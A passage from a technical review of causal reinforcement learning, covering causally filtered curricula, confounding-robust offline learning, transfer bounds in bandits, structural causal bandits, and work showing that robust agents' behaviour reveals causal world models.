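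- PLR, short for prioritized level replay, returns to levels from which the agent seems to have most to learn.
- Goal-GAN uses a neural network to propose goals of intermediate difficulty.
- Currot moves the practice tasks gradually towards the target while keeping the agent's reward above a threshold.

In Colored Sokoban, the box game from the previous section, the generators could fix the box's colour and change where the agent and the box start. In Button Maze, the agent has to reach a goal square at the right time, and the generators could change the agent's starting position and the goal's colour. Until the agent presses a button, the goal switches randomly between red and green, and stepping on it earns 1 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise, an average of −0.6.

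The paper describes the button's effect in two ways. In the main text, pressing it turns the goal green and makes it safe. In the appendix's equations, pressing it makes the goal's colour show whether the hidden variable is favourable, which it is only 20% of the time. Under the second description, fixing the colour hides the agent's only clue about when to step forward, much as painting the box does in Sokoban.

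In both games, the agents received images and learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. A third game, Continuous Button Maze, replaces the grid with an open area and the images with a short list of numbers. Its agents learned with SAC, an algorithm suited to continuous movements. The generators could also set whether the button started pressed.

Each experiment used five random seeds. The researchers reported the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores to limit the influence of unusually good or bad runs. In all three games, agents trained with the unfiltered generators failed to converge to a good policy. With the filter, agents trained with any of the four generators converged and did better than agents trained only in the target. The agent that avoided the box in the demonstration by Li and colleagues had trained with unfiltered Currot.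 An agent trained with the filtered version pushed the yellow box to the goal.

Most of the tasks that the unfiltered generators produced failed the test. The table gives the percentages with 95% confidence intervals:

| Game | ALP-GMM | PLR | Goal-GAN | Currot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored Sokoban | 68.1 ± 0.7 | 69.1 ± 2.8 | 66.4 ± 1.8 | 68.4 ± 1.1 |
| Button Maze | 88.4 ± 0.4 | 87.3 ± 3.8 | 90.3 ± 0.3 | 88.6 ± 1.0 |
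| Continuous Button Maze | 85.8 ± 0.8 | 83.6 ± 14.5 | 80.6 ± 19.6 | 47.7 ± 32 |

The Sokoban figures are close to two thirds, the share expected from choosing at random between leaving the box's colour alone, painting it yellow and painting it blue. If the tasks were encoded roughly this way, the generators' measures of difficulty and progress barely helped them avoid harmful tasks.

A calculation shows why the remaining third wasn't enough to correct the agent. Suppose the three kinds of task are equally common and the agent spends equally long beside the goal in each. An unpainted box is yellow only a quarter of the time, so 80% of the yellow boxes the agent sees there are painted. Pushing a painted box earns −5 on average, so pushing a yellow box earns 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 10 = −2, and the agent does better by not pushing. It can't recognise a painted box by watching whether the colour changes,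 because its network receives one image at a time.

The experiments are good evidence that these edits do harm, but weaker evidence that the method works in general. The researchers designed the games and so knew their causal diagrams. In practice, the filter stopped the generators from changing one parameter, the colour, which also left them fewer tasks to search. A comparison that stopped them from changing a harmless parameter instead would have shown whether the smaller search contributed to the improvement.

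The confounder is also easier to infer in these games than in many real problems. Li and colleagues explain that they could use standard algorithms because other variables reveal the confounder in the target and in every aligned source task. The games therefore test whether a curriculum removes a reliable clue to the confounder. An agent in a hospital would often have only a noisy clue, even in the target task.

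### Correcting the mix of hidden cases

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) addresses curriculum bias without forbidding edits. This bias arises when a generator changes how often different hidden conditions occur. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) explains that it can make the learned policy suboptimal if the agent can't fully determine those conditions when it acts.

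In the sensor example from the first section, suppose both hidden states are equally common and the sensor is right 90% of the time, so an agent that follows it fails in 10% of cases. If a generator replays failures ten times as often as successes, the sensor is wrong in 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%, of the practice cases. The best policy for those cases is to reverse the reading, which earns only 0.1 in the target.

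The 2022 paper's remedy, SAMPLR, lets the generator favour some situations over others, but trains the agent as if the hidden conditions in each one came from their true distribution, given everything the agent has observed so far. In the sensor example, SAMPLR redraws the hidden state after each reading so that it agrees with the sensor 90% of the time. The generator can still give the agent extra practice with readings of 1 without changing how often those readings are correct.

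SAMPLR can therefore use curricula that the graph test would reject. But unlike the test, which needs only a diagram, it needs the true distribution of the hidden conditions.

### Estimating differences between tasks from experience

A designer who has no diagram might try to use the agent's own experience to measure how tasks differ. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train several copies of neural networks that reconstruct states and actions and predict the next state and the reward. When the copies disagree about a new task, the method treats the task as causally unfamiliar. It combines this disagreement with the agent's recent gain in reward to guide Currot's choice of tasks.

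To check the score, Cho and colleagues trained the networks on one simulated block-moving task and then tested them on versions with larger blocks, stronger actions and larger rewards. Disagreement about states, actions and transitions rose steadily as the tasks became more different from the original, but disagreement about rewards showed no clear trend. The researchers suggest this was because rewards were too rare in the randomly collected data.

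In a task where a point must pass through a narrow gate, the method averaged a return of 6.17 over ten seeds, compared with 5.6 for Currot. On a simulated two-legged walker, it matched Currot with less variation in one setting. In another, which used only three seeds, it had the highest average of the methods tested.

The method doesn't replace the causal filter, because it assumes a deterministic environment with no hidden variables and selects unfamiliar tasks without checking whether their best policies match the target's. A painted yellow box looks like an ordinary one, so disagreement about states would not reveal the difference. The harm appears in the rewards, the one component for which the score had no clear trend.

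### Learning from confounded demonstrations

Later work by Li and colleagues mostly concerns a different source of training data, records of someone else's behaviour. Like the clinic records in the first section, these can make the worse of two policies look better.

Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, look for a policy that performs well in the worst environment consistent with the recorded data. They tested their method on twelve Atari games with added confounding. The method outperformed the standard algorithm DQN in every game that had unobserved confounders and where the demonstrator and the learner saw different inputs.

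In the clinic's records, 80% of patients received treatment 1 and 37.5% of those recovered, so giving it to everyone would cure at least 0.8 × 37.5% = 30% of patients. Nobody who received treatment 0 recovered, so its guaranteed cure rate is 0%. A learner that plans for the worst case therefore chooses treatment 1, although treatment 0 is better.

*Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2026) studies robots and other agents that learn from images. The demonstrators choose actions using precise information about the state, while the learner gets only blurry images. Li and colleagues report that leading methods perform well when they also receive the precise information, but much worse with images. Confounding probably explains only part of this drop, since blurry images also give any learner less information. The paper develops a training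 objective intended to withstand the confounding, for policies that can represent complicated distributions of actions.

*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies worst-case reasoning to agents that learn to reach goals. The method treats what happened after the recorded actions as known and makes pessimistic assumptions about what would have happened after other actions. This gives a lower bound on how much time the agent will spend at the goal. In discrete and continuous mazes, the method was more robust than methods that ignored confounding. The experiments do not yet include tasks such as handling objects.

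If the agent can still experiment, it doesn't have to settle for a cautious policy. In what Bareinboim and colleagues call causal offline-to-online learning, the agent first learns what it can from records and then improves by trial and error. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) and its successor for simulated robots, *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use the records to design extra rewards that guide the experiments.

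The method for robots estimates an upper bound Φ(s) on the reward obtainable from each state s. It uses this bound for potential shaping, the technique from the first section that preserves the set of optimal policies. Without discounting, moving from state s to state s′ earns a bonus of Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, so the bonuses add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If every episode ends at potential zero, this total is −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), where s<sub>0</sub> is the starting state, whatever the agent does.

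A poor estimate of Φ can therefore slow learning, but it can't change which policy is best. The graph test would reject this change because it alters the mechanism of a reward downstream of the agent's actions. The test can't represent the cancellation that makes the change harmless.

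## When the best policy does change: reusing source data, 2017 to 2026

If a hidden cause shifts far enough to change the best policy, an agent can't rely on the policy from the source environment, but the source data may still be useful. An agent that learns by trial and error in the target environment loses reward whenever it tries a poor action, and the source data can sometimes show that an action isn't worth trying.

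Most research on this uses multi-armed bandits, which are like the contextual bandits described earlier except that the agent sees no inputs before it acts. Rewards range from 0 to 1. The usual measure of performance is cumulative regret, the total expected reward the agent loses compared with taking the best action every time.

### Limits from confounded records

In 2017 Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied two agents in the same environment. The first sees a context U before it acts. The second can't see U and learns only which actions the first agent took and the reward from each.

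Copying the recorded averages can badly mislead the second agent. In one example, U has two parts, U<sub>1</sub> and U<sub>2</sub>, each equal to 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The reward is U<sub>2</sub> if the action matches U<sub>1</sub>, and 1 − U<sub>2</sub> if it doesn't. The first agent always matches U<sub>1</sub>, so both actions average 0.9 in its records. For an agent that can't see U<sub>1</sub>, action 0 averages 0.18 and action 1 averages 0.82.

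The researchers treated 500 of these records as experimental results and gave them to Thompson sampling, an algorithm that picks each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one. The algorithm did much worse than it did with no records.

The records do support a weaker conclusion. In cases where the first agent took action x, they show what x earned. In all other cases the reward of x could have been anything from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no reward, this gives

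P(x, Y = 1) ≤ E[Y | do(x)] ≤ P(x, Y = 1) + 1 − P(x).

In the example, action 1 must earn between 0.81 and 0.91, and action 0 between 0.09 and 0.99. The first section's clinic records likewise imply a cure rate between 30% and 50% for treatment 1 and between 0% and 80% for treatment 0.

Limits of this kind can never rule out an action by themselves. Anyone who did well on one action might have done equally well on another, so no action's upper limit is below another's lower limit.

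### How limits can rule out an action

Some experimental control over the source data can separate the intervals. Zhang and Bareinboim consider a source in which researchers set a variable that influences the action but affects the reward only through it. Suppose researchers randomly invite half of a group of patients to switch from an old drug to a new one, and patients then decide for themselves:

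- Of the invited patients, 90% take the new drug, and 72% take it and recover. The new drug would therefore cure between 72% and 82% of all patients.
- Of the others, 90% stay on the old drug, and 45% stay on it and recover. The old drug would therefore cure between 45% and 55%.

The highest possible figure for the old drug is below the lowest possible figure for the new one, so a learner treating the same kind of patients can rule out the old drug without trying it.

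The 2017 algorithm, B-kl-UCB, first drops every such action. It then works like a standard upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm, which computes the highest reward that is still plausible for each action and takes the action with the highest figure. Unlike the standard algorithm, B-kl-UCB caps this figure at the action's upper limit.

If a poor action's upper limit is below the best action's true reward, the number of times the algorithm tries that action in T rounds grows only as log log T. Otherwise it grows as log T, as it would without the records. At the clinic, treatment 1 can't cure more than 50% of patients. If treatment 0 cured 60%, which the records allow, a learner would soon stop trying treatment 1. But treatment 0 really cures 40%, so the limit brings no such gain.

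Source experiments may not help at all if the source agent set a later variable directly but the target agent can influence it only through an earlier one. In that case, Zhang and Bareinboim's bounds are the same for both of the target agent's actions, so they can't show which action is better.

### Other diagrams and a prior over models

The 2017 results cover three specific settings. *Transportability for Bandits with Data from Different Environments* (Bellot, Malek and Chiappa, 2023) extended the idea to any causal diagram with discrete observed variables, and to environments that differ in any of their mechanisms.

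Their opening example concerns the dose of a blood-pressure drug for Alzheimer's patients, with a biomarker as the reward. Older patients make up 60% of the historical data but only 40% of a new trial. Under the low dose, the biomarker is 1 for older patients and 0 for younger ones. Under the high dose, it is 1 for half the patients at any age. The low dose therefore has a higher average reward than the high dose in the historical population (0.6 versus 0.5) but a lower one in the trial (0.4 versus 0.5). As in the hospital example, the best choice changes because the agent must pick one dose for patients of all ages.

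The method starts with a probability distribution over all the models that fit the diagram. Hidden causes could take any form, but when the observed variables are discrete, the agent can replace each hidden cause with a variable that has finitely many values. In the Alzheimer's diagram, if every observed variable is yes-or-no, 32 values are enough for the hidden cause shared by the dose and the biomarker.

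The agent first uses the source data to update its beliefs about every mechanism without a selection node. It then uses Thompson sampling. In each round it draws a model at random from its current beliefs, takes the action that is best in that model, and updates its beliefs with the result.

Bellot and colleagues prove that the expected regret over T rounds is at most

Γ√(H · T),

where H is the entropy of the best action given the source data, a measure of how uncertain the agent is about which action is best. Γ limits how much regret the agent incurs for the information it gains. If the source data settle the question, H is zero and so is the regret. With two equally likely candidates, H is 0.69. If the source data make one of them 95% likely to be best, H falls to 0.20 and the bound falls by about 46%.

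This guarantee holds on average over the agent's starting beliefs. Even a very large number of confounded records leaves a range of possible rewards, and the starting beliefs determine which values in that range the agent thinks likely. If those beliefs are poor, the agent may need many experiments to correct them.

In *Transfer learning in latent contextual bandits with covariate shift through causal transportability*, Deng, Kyrki and Baumann (2025) study a related problem in which the agent sees a proxy for a hidden context.

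### A shortlist that is the same in every environment

So far, each agent has controlled a single variable. In a structural causal bandit, an action can set any combination of variables. With three binary variables, there are 27 possible actions, because the agent can set each variable to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone.

Park and Lee shorten this list using a result that Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published in 2018 and extended in 2019. A set of variables is a possibly-optimal minimal intervention set if it meets two conditions:

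- No variable in the set is redundant.
- In at least one model with the given diagram, the best way of setting these variables beats the best way of setting any other minimal set.

For example, a doctor recommends a treatment (X<sub>1</sub>), the patient takes one (X<sub>2</sub>), and the patient may recover (Y). Something the doctor notices about the patient affects both the recommendation and recovery, so the diagram is X<sub>1</sub> → X<sub>2</sub> → Y with X<sub>1</sub> ↔ Y. An agent could leave everything alone, dictate the recommendation or dictate the treatment.

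Setting the recommendation can't beat setting the best treatment, because a recommendation that ignores the patient produces some mixture of treatments, and a mixture can't do better than the best treatment in it. Leaving everything alone can be the best choice, because the doctor may be matching treatments to patients. The only policies worth comparing are therefore leaving everything alone and setting the treatment.

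If the agent can't set the treatment, setting the recommendation goes back on the shortlist. In Park and Lee's numerical version, the best treatment yields 0.55, the best recommendation 0.525, and not intervening 0.4375. An analyst who only crossed the treatment off the original shortlist would be left with not intervening, the worst of the three options.

The shortlist depends only on the diagram and on which variables the agent can set. It is therefore the same in the source and the target, however much their hidden causes differ, and it always includes a best action. (It may be longer than necessary. When some variables are outside the agent's control, the proof that every entry could be best may need those variables to take more values than they really do.)

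### Houston and Boston again

The two-city example from the section on transportability shows what a shortlist leaves undecided. Giving everyone the blood-pressure drug controls blood pressure in 60% of people in Houston and 30% in Boston. Giving it to nobody does so in 40% and 70%, so the better choice reverses. (The outcome equation that Park and Lee printed in 2025 also requires people to take the anti-diabetic drug. Under that equation, the figures would be 0% with the blood-pressure drug in both cities and 40% and 70% without it, so withholding it would be best in both.)

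The 2026 version keeps the example but drops the numbers. The shortlist in both cities is to control the blood-pressure drug alone or to control both drugs. The shortlist doesn't show whether to give or withhold the blood-pressure drug, and that choice reverses between the cities.

Houston's data can't determine the best choice for Boston either. The mechanisms that determine blood pressure and anti-diabetic drug use may both differ in Boston, so an effect measured in Houston doesn't constrain the effect there. In this example, the blood-pressure drug backfires for exactly the people who take the anti-diabetic drug. The diagram doesn't show this, but an analyst who knew it could work out Boston's best choice from the fact that 70% of people there take the anti-diabetic drug.

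### Combining several sources

When some mechanisms do match, Park and Lee split the target reward into factors and take each from a suitable source, as Correa and Bareinboim's algorithm does. If they can't compute a factor exactly, they use bounds like those from 2017.

In their first task, B influences A and the reward, A influences the reward, and a hidden cause affects both A and the reward. A's mechanism may differ in the target. The only source data come from an experiment that set B. The diagram reduces nine possible actions to six:

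| Action | Lower limit | True reward | Upper limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | keep |
| B = 1 | 0 | 0.59 | 1 | keep |
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0.1675 | 1 | 1 | keep |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0.2965 | 0.545 | 0.794 | drop |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 0.8325 | 1 | 1 | keep |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0.2935 | 0.59 | 0.796 | drop |

If the agent sets only B, A follows its own mechanism, which may have changed, so the source data put no limits on the reward. Setting A as well removes that mechanism. When the source experimenters set B to 0, A was 1 in 83.25% of cases, and the reward was 1 in all of those. Setting A to 1 would have changed nothing in those cases, so setting A to 1 and B to 0 earns at least 0.8325 on average. The agent drops two other actions because they can't earn that much.

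A second kind of upper limit comes from considering an agent that can set more variables. This extra control never lowers the best attainable reward, so any upper limit on what that agent could earn also applies to the real one. In another example, the real agent can set only B, and the source data give an upper limit of 0.8066 for B = 1. But a source experiment on C shows that an agent able to set A, B and C could earn at most 0.7697, so the upper limit for B = 1 falls to that value.

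### The regret guarantee and the experiments

The resulting algorithm, TRUCB, drops what it can, tries each remaining action once, and then uses a UCB rule that respects the limits. Its expected regret over T rounds is at most

Σ Δ<sub>x</sub> + ln(2κT<sup>2</sup>) · Σ (32σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup>/Δ<sub>x</sub> + 8/3) + 1.

Here κ is the number of actions kept, Δ<sub>x</sub> is how much less action x earns than the best one, and σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> is the largest variance that action x's limits allow for a yes-or-no reward. The first sum covers every action kept, and the second covers only the inferior actions whose upper limits are at least as high as the best action's true reward.

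In the first task, B = 1 is the only inferior action left. Over 10,000 rounds, the guarantee limits regret to about 456, while the average regret in simulations was 13. The guarantee is therefore loose, but it is still far below the 4,100 that always choosing B = 1 would lose.

Park and Lee ran three tasks 1,000 times each. Their 2026 results replace those of 2025, after corrections to the algorithm and to one of the tasks. The table gives average regret after 10,000 rounds:

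| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard UCB, all actions | 247.1 | 67.1 | 248.6 |
| Standard UCB, shortlist | 94.8 | 67.1 | 132.7 |
| New UCB rule, shortlist | 38.1 | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| New UCB rule, shortlist and source limits | 13.0 | 55.4 | 32.2 |

The third row matters because TRUCB also uses a better rule for judging which rewards are plausible. The difference between the last two rows is due to the source data alone, and it is large in tasks 1 and 3, where the limits eliminate actions.

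In task 2 the source limits eliminate no actions, and the gain is small and unreliable. The standard deviation across runs was 60.7 with the source limits and 6.7 without them. Using the source limits but leaving out the cap from the better-equipped agent raised regret to 123.9, almost twice what it was with no source limits. This is probably because the best action had an upper limit of 0.1004 and a worse action had one of 0.1451, so an optimistic algorithm kept returning to the worse action. The cap lowers both limits to 0.096. Correct information can therefore slow learning if it is more precise about the good action than about the bad one.

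In all three tasks the source and target had identical parameters, although the selection nodes allowed for differences. The algorithm also received the exact source probabilities, not estimates from a sample. So the experiments show how much valid limits help, but not how well the method works when the diagram is wrong or data is scarce.

A wrong diagram could cause lasting losses because the agent never tries an action it has dropped. Suppose the reward in the two-city example is controlled blood pressure, and an analyst puts a selection node only on the anti-diabetic drug. The algorithm would treat Houston's 60% and 40% as exact for Boston and drop the option of withholding the blood-pressure drug. It would then lose 0.4 per round indefinitely, with no way to discover the mistake.

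### When the agent can't experiment

Liao and colleagues address the harder case where the agent must choose a policy for the target using only existing records. They combine S-admissibility with methods for correcting hidden confounding, and use sources that each match a different part of the target.

Suppose a hospital has to choose between an old and a new antibiotic before a test shows whether a patient's infection is resistant. The old drug cures 60% of patients everywhere. Hospital 1 matches the target in how well the new drug works on each type of infection, and hospital 2 matches it in how common resistance is:

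| | Resistant infections | New drug cures, non-resistant | New drug cures, resistant | New drug cures, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 20% | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Hospital 2 | 70% | 95% | 60% | 70.5% |
| Target | 70% | 90% | 30% | 48% |

The new drug is better in both source hospitals, but the old one is better in the target. Pooling the records would favour the new drug. Combining hospital 1's cure rates with hospital 2's share of resistant infections gives the correct 48%.

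This calculation needs the true effects of the drugs, which confounded records don't show directly. Liao and colleagues recover them with instruments, variables that influence the action but are unrelated to the hidden causes and affect the reward only through the variables in the model. Suppose 80% of patients get a drug and 56% recover when one doctor is on duty, while 30% get it and 46% recover when another is. If the doctors' schedule is unrelated to who the patients are, a 50-point difference in treatment produced a 10-point difference in recovery, so the drug raises recovery by 20 points.

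In the general method, X is the context the policy sees, W is a side variable such as resistance, and Z<sub>1</sub> and Z<sub>2</sub> are the instruments. The analyst looks for a function h that satisfies

E<sub>1</sub>[h(W, A, X) − Y | Z<sub>1</sub>, Z<sub>2</sub>] = 0,

where E<sub>1</sub> is an average in the first source. Averaging h(W, a, x) over the second source's distribution of W, among cases with context x, gives the target reward of action a.

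The method makes two strong assumptions. The first is that hidden causes can add to or subtract from the reward but can't change the effect of an action. This excludes the sensor example, where the hidden state determines which action is right. The second is that the instruments vary enough to determine h uniquely. If W, A and X are all yes-or-no variables, h has eight unknown values, but two yes-or-no instruments supply only four equations.

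A second version covers a W that the action influences, such as a side effect. Hidden causes may then confound the action's effect on W too, so Liao and colleagues add a second equation that uses Z<sub>2</sub> as a proxy for them. As printed, however, the assumptions make Z<sub>2</sub> independent of the hidden causes once the context is known, and also independent of Z<sub>1</sub> and the action. The second equation then has a solution only if the average of h in the second source, for a given action and context, doesn't depend on Z<sub>1</sub>. In that case, the ordinary average of h for each action and context gives the right answer without the proxy.

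Because the data are finite, many versions of h fit them about equally well. The algorithm, CAT-CCB, collects these into a confidence set and chooses the policy whose worst value across the set is highest. For example, it would prefer an action that earns between 0.58 and 0.62 to one that earns between 0.50 and 0.80. This guards against choosing an action that looks good only because the records contain few cases of it.

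When h comes from a bounded linear class with a fixed number of parameters, the bound on the policy's shortfall from the best one shrinks in proportion to N<sup>−1/2</sup>, where N is the sample size, so four times as much data halves it. Another algorithm, CAT-CMDP, extends the approach to sequences of decisions, assuming linear functions and normally distributed noise in how the state changes. Numerical experiments with confounded data from differing sources support the framework.

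The confidence set allows for sampling error but not for false assumptions. If the doctor on duty also affects recovery through the quality of care, more data will narrow the set around the wrong answer.

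## What changes in optimal behaviour reveal about the diagram, 2024 to 2026

A change in the best policy is evidence about the causal diagram. Suppose an agent follows a noisy sensor, an engineer alters only the sensor, and the best response to the same reading reverses. The graph test must then fail in the true diagram, because the test passes only if the change leaves the best action the same. Since the agent knows the reading, an open path from the selection node must enter the sensor and leave along another arrow that points into it. A single reversal is therefore enough to infer a hidden confounder, a variable that the agent doesn't see but that influences the reading and is connected to the reward.

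If the best action stays the same, we learn much less, because an open path can leave it unchanged, as the sensor example in the first section showed.

### Reading a model off the switching points

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an observer who sees how an agent responds to many changes in its environment could learn nearly everything that matters to the reward.

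Their task has one decision and a known reward function. The diagram includes every common cause as a node of its own, and the agent may see only some of the variables. They make two main assumptions:

- The action affects the reward directly, but doesn't affect any other variable that influences the reward.
- The best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. In particular, no single action is best in every state.

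Richens and Everitt consider shifts that are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone. For example, a shift can fix the value, flip it or add a constant. Shifts can also hide inputs from the agent, and a mixture applies one shift with some probability and another otherwise. They avoid more general changes because describing them can require already knowing the diagram's arrows. For example, making Y depend on X would create a cycle if X already depends on Y.

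The agent knows which shift has occurred, and its regret per decision must be at most δ after every mixture of local interventions. Theorem 1 covers δ = 0. For almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's policies determine the arrows and probabilities among all variables that influence the reward, directly or indirectly.

The sensor example meets the assumptions. The hidden state U is 1 with probability p, the reading C equals U with probability q, and the agent earns 1 for matching U. Let p = 0.2 and q = 0.9, and suppose an observer knows the reward function but not p or q.

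To find p, the observer hides the sensor and considers a mixture that leaves the environment alone with probability r and otherwise forces U to be 1. Choosing 1 beats choosing 0 by 2p − 1 in the unaltered environment and by 1 in the forced one, so its average advantage is

r(2p − 1) + (1 − r) = 1 − 2r(1 − p).

The agent should choose 1 when r is small and 0 when r is large. It switches where the advantage is zero, at r = 1/(2(1 − p)) = 0.625. An observer who finds that switch can solve for p = 0.2. One way to find it is to draw r at random many times and record how often the agent chooses 1. (The paper's simplified proof prints the two sides of the switch the wrong way round, but the full proof has them right.)

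The same method gives the sensor's accuracy. This time the agent sees the reading, and the observer looks at its response to a reading of 1:

| Quantity to find | With probability r | Otherwise | Switch at r = | Inferred value, (1 − r)/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reading 1 when U = 0 | fix U at 0 | fix U and C at 1 | 0.909 | 0.1 |
| Chance of reading 1 when U = 1 | fix U at 1 | fix U at 0 and C at 1 | 0.526 | 0.9 |

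The two chances differ, so U influences C. Fixing the reading at 0 or 1 while hiding it from the agent leaves the first switch at 0.625, so C doesn't influence U. In larger diagrams, the proof works backwards from the direct causes of the reward, holding the other variables fixed to identify each new mechanism.

Theorem 2 allows some regret. If δ = 0.05, the agent can switch anywhere between r = 0.594 and r = 0.656 in the first test, so the observer's estimate of p can range from 0.16 to 0.24. For small δ, the errors grow in proportion to δ. The observer may miss arrows whose effects are about as small as these errors, but won't add false ones.

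Richens and Everitt tried a version of the method on 1,000 randomly generated tasks, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. They allowed regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected reward between the two actions before the shift. The method found the right arrow in about 90% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They simulated the agents by computing the best action and choosing at random between the two whenever the other action's regret was within the limit. The experiment therefore tests the inference, but not whether trained agents behave this way.

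### What the theorem requires and what it leaves out

The theorem covers variables that the agent can't see, but the observer needs a complete list of the relevant variables, including hidden common causes, and their possible values. The shifts must also act directly on the hidden variables. Richens and Everitt give the example of two diseases that doctors can cure but can't observe. An observer could work out how the diseases are related by curing one and watching how doctors change their use of a painkiller. The theorem doesn't provide a way to detect a confounder missing from the list, although a reversal like the one at the start of this section can reveal one.

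Richens and Everitt show that the agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that its full collection of policies, one per shift, contains the same information as the model. Their result does not establish how the agent stores that information or whether it reasons with it. An agent that retrained after every shift could also produce these policies, but some of the information would then come from the data it collected in each new environment.

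"Almost all tasks" means that the exceptions have probability zero if the task's parameters are drawn from a continuous distribution. People don't choose reward functions that way, and some exceptions are common in practice. For example, when a reward includes an added bonus that is the same for every action, no amount of behaviour reveals what causes the bonus.

The theorem also doesn't cover selection bias, changes to the agent's goal, or most sequential problems, in which actions change the state of the world. Richens and Everitt expect, but don't prove, that the theorem extends to sequential problems. An agent that copes with only a few kinds of shift may reveal only part of the model.

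The result limits what a learner can do with data from one environment. If the records include both U and C, they fit U → C and C → U equally well. Suppose someone then fixes the reading C at 1 and the agent knows this. If U causes C, the chance that U is 1 is still 20%, so the agent should choose 0. If C causes U, the chance is 69%, so it should choose 1. No learner can guarantee the right choice from those records alone. Results in transportability theory set similar limits but require the learner's background knowledge to take the form of a diagram, whereas Richens and Everitt assume nothing about how the learner arrives at its policies.

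*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals. It also shows that an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need to know the probabilities of moving from one state to another. If the left door leads to the desired room more often than the right door, the agent can choose left without knowing either frequency.

### What behaviour in one environment leaves open

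An observer usually sees an agent in only one or a few environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what such an observer can predict about the agent's choices in other environments. They assume that the agent maximises expected reward according to some causal model that correctly gives the effects of every action in the original environment.

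Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A variable Z describes blood pressure. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. The table shows whether each type does well on treatment 0 and on treatment 1, in that order, under two models:

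| Patient type | Usual Z | Original environment, both models | Z fixed at 1, first model | Z fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | 0 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Share doing well | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

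The models agree about everything in the original environment, but once Z is fixed, treatment 1 is best under the first model and treatment 0 is best under the second. Either model could describe the real patients, so the observer can't tell which treatment is best or which one the AI will choose.

The uncertainty comes from the three types whose Z is usually 0, because nobody has seen how they respond when Z is 1. Treatment 0 could help 20% to 80% of patients, and treatment 1 could help 40% to 100%. Zhang and Bareinboim derived the same kind of limits from confounded records.

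An observer can make predictions when the new situation was already common. Suppose 90% of patients already have Z = 1, and the change sets Z to 1 for everyone. If 70% of all patients have Z = 1 and do well on treatment 1, while 40% have Z = 1 and do well on treatment 0, then after the change treatment 1 must help at least 70% and treatment 0 at most 50%, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, their condition for ruling out an action is exact when the shift fixes variables at known values. Watching the agent in several environments can narrow these limits.

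If the agent learns only that certain mechanisms have changed and not how, an observer without a diagram can't rule out any action, whatever the agent did before. But if the observer knows that the agent's model fits a particular diagram, and the change passes the graph test on that diagram, the same actions stay best however the mechanisms changed.

### When the records fit many diagrams

Independence tests on records usually can't identify a single diagram. Diagrams that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class, and the tests can't tell its members apart. For two correlated variables, the class includes X → Y, X ← Y and X ↔ Y.

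A partial ancestral graph summarises the whole class, allowing for hidden variables. Each end of an edge has one of three marks:

- A tail at X means that X influences the variable at the other end, directly or through others, in every compatible diagram.
- An arrowhead at X means that X doesn't influence that variable in any of them.
- A circle means that the compatible diagrams disagree.

An algorithm called Fast Causal Inference builds this graph from independence tests. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables and removes an edge if its two variables are independent given some set of the others. If A and B each have an edge to C but not to each other, and C was not in the set that gave their independence, the algorithm marks C as a collider by putting arrowheads at C on both edges. Further rules fill in other marks. Like the search for stable inputs, the method relies on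 faithfulness.

In an example from Park and Lee, A and B are independent, and A and Y are independent given B and C. The algorithm returns

A ∘→ C ←∘ B, with B → Y and C → Y.

Park and Lee call the edge C → Y visible, meaning that the records rule out a hidden common cause of C and Y. Such a cause would make C a collider between A and Y, so A and Y would no longer be independent given B and C. The edge B → Y isn't visible, so B and Y may share a hidden cause.

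Park and Lee consider an agent that can set any of these variables, and look for sets worth setting in at least one compatible graph. They first discard any set with a variable that can't affect the reward except through the others in the set. They then adapt the test for possibly optimal sets in a known diagram. That test removes the arrows into a set and considers only variables that influence the reward. It starts a group with the reward and repeatedly adds variables that share a hidden cause with a member of the group or are downstream of one. The set is possibly optimal if it consists of exactly the variables outside the group that directly cause a member of it. A partial ancestral graph doesn't show every hidden cause, so the method uses visible edges to establish where there can't be one. Park and Lee prove that their search finds exactly the sets that are possibly optimal in at least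 one compatible ancestral graph.

If A, B and C are yes-or-no variables, the agent has 27 possible actions. Working through the compatible diagrams by hand leaves nine:

| Variables to set | Number of actions | A case in which this can be best |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | hidden causes link B to Y and A to C |
| A | 2 | A influences C, and a hidden cause links B to Y |
| C | 2 | a hidden cause links B to Y |
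| B and C | 4 | no hidden cause links B to Y |

The agent never needs to set B alone. If it did, C would follow its own mechanism, and because C and Y share no hidden cause, the agent could do at least as well by also setting C to its best value.

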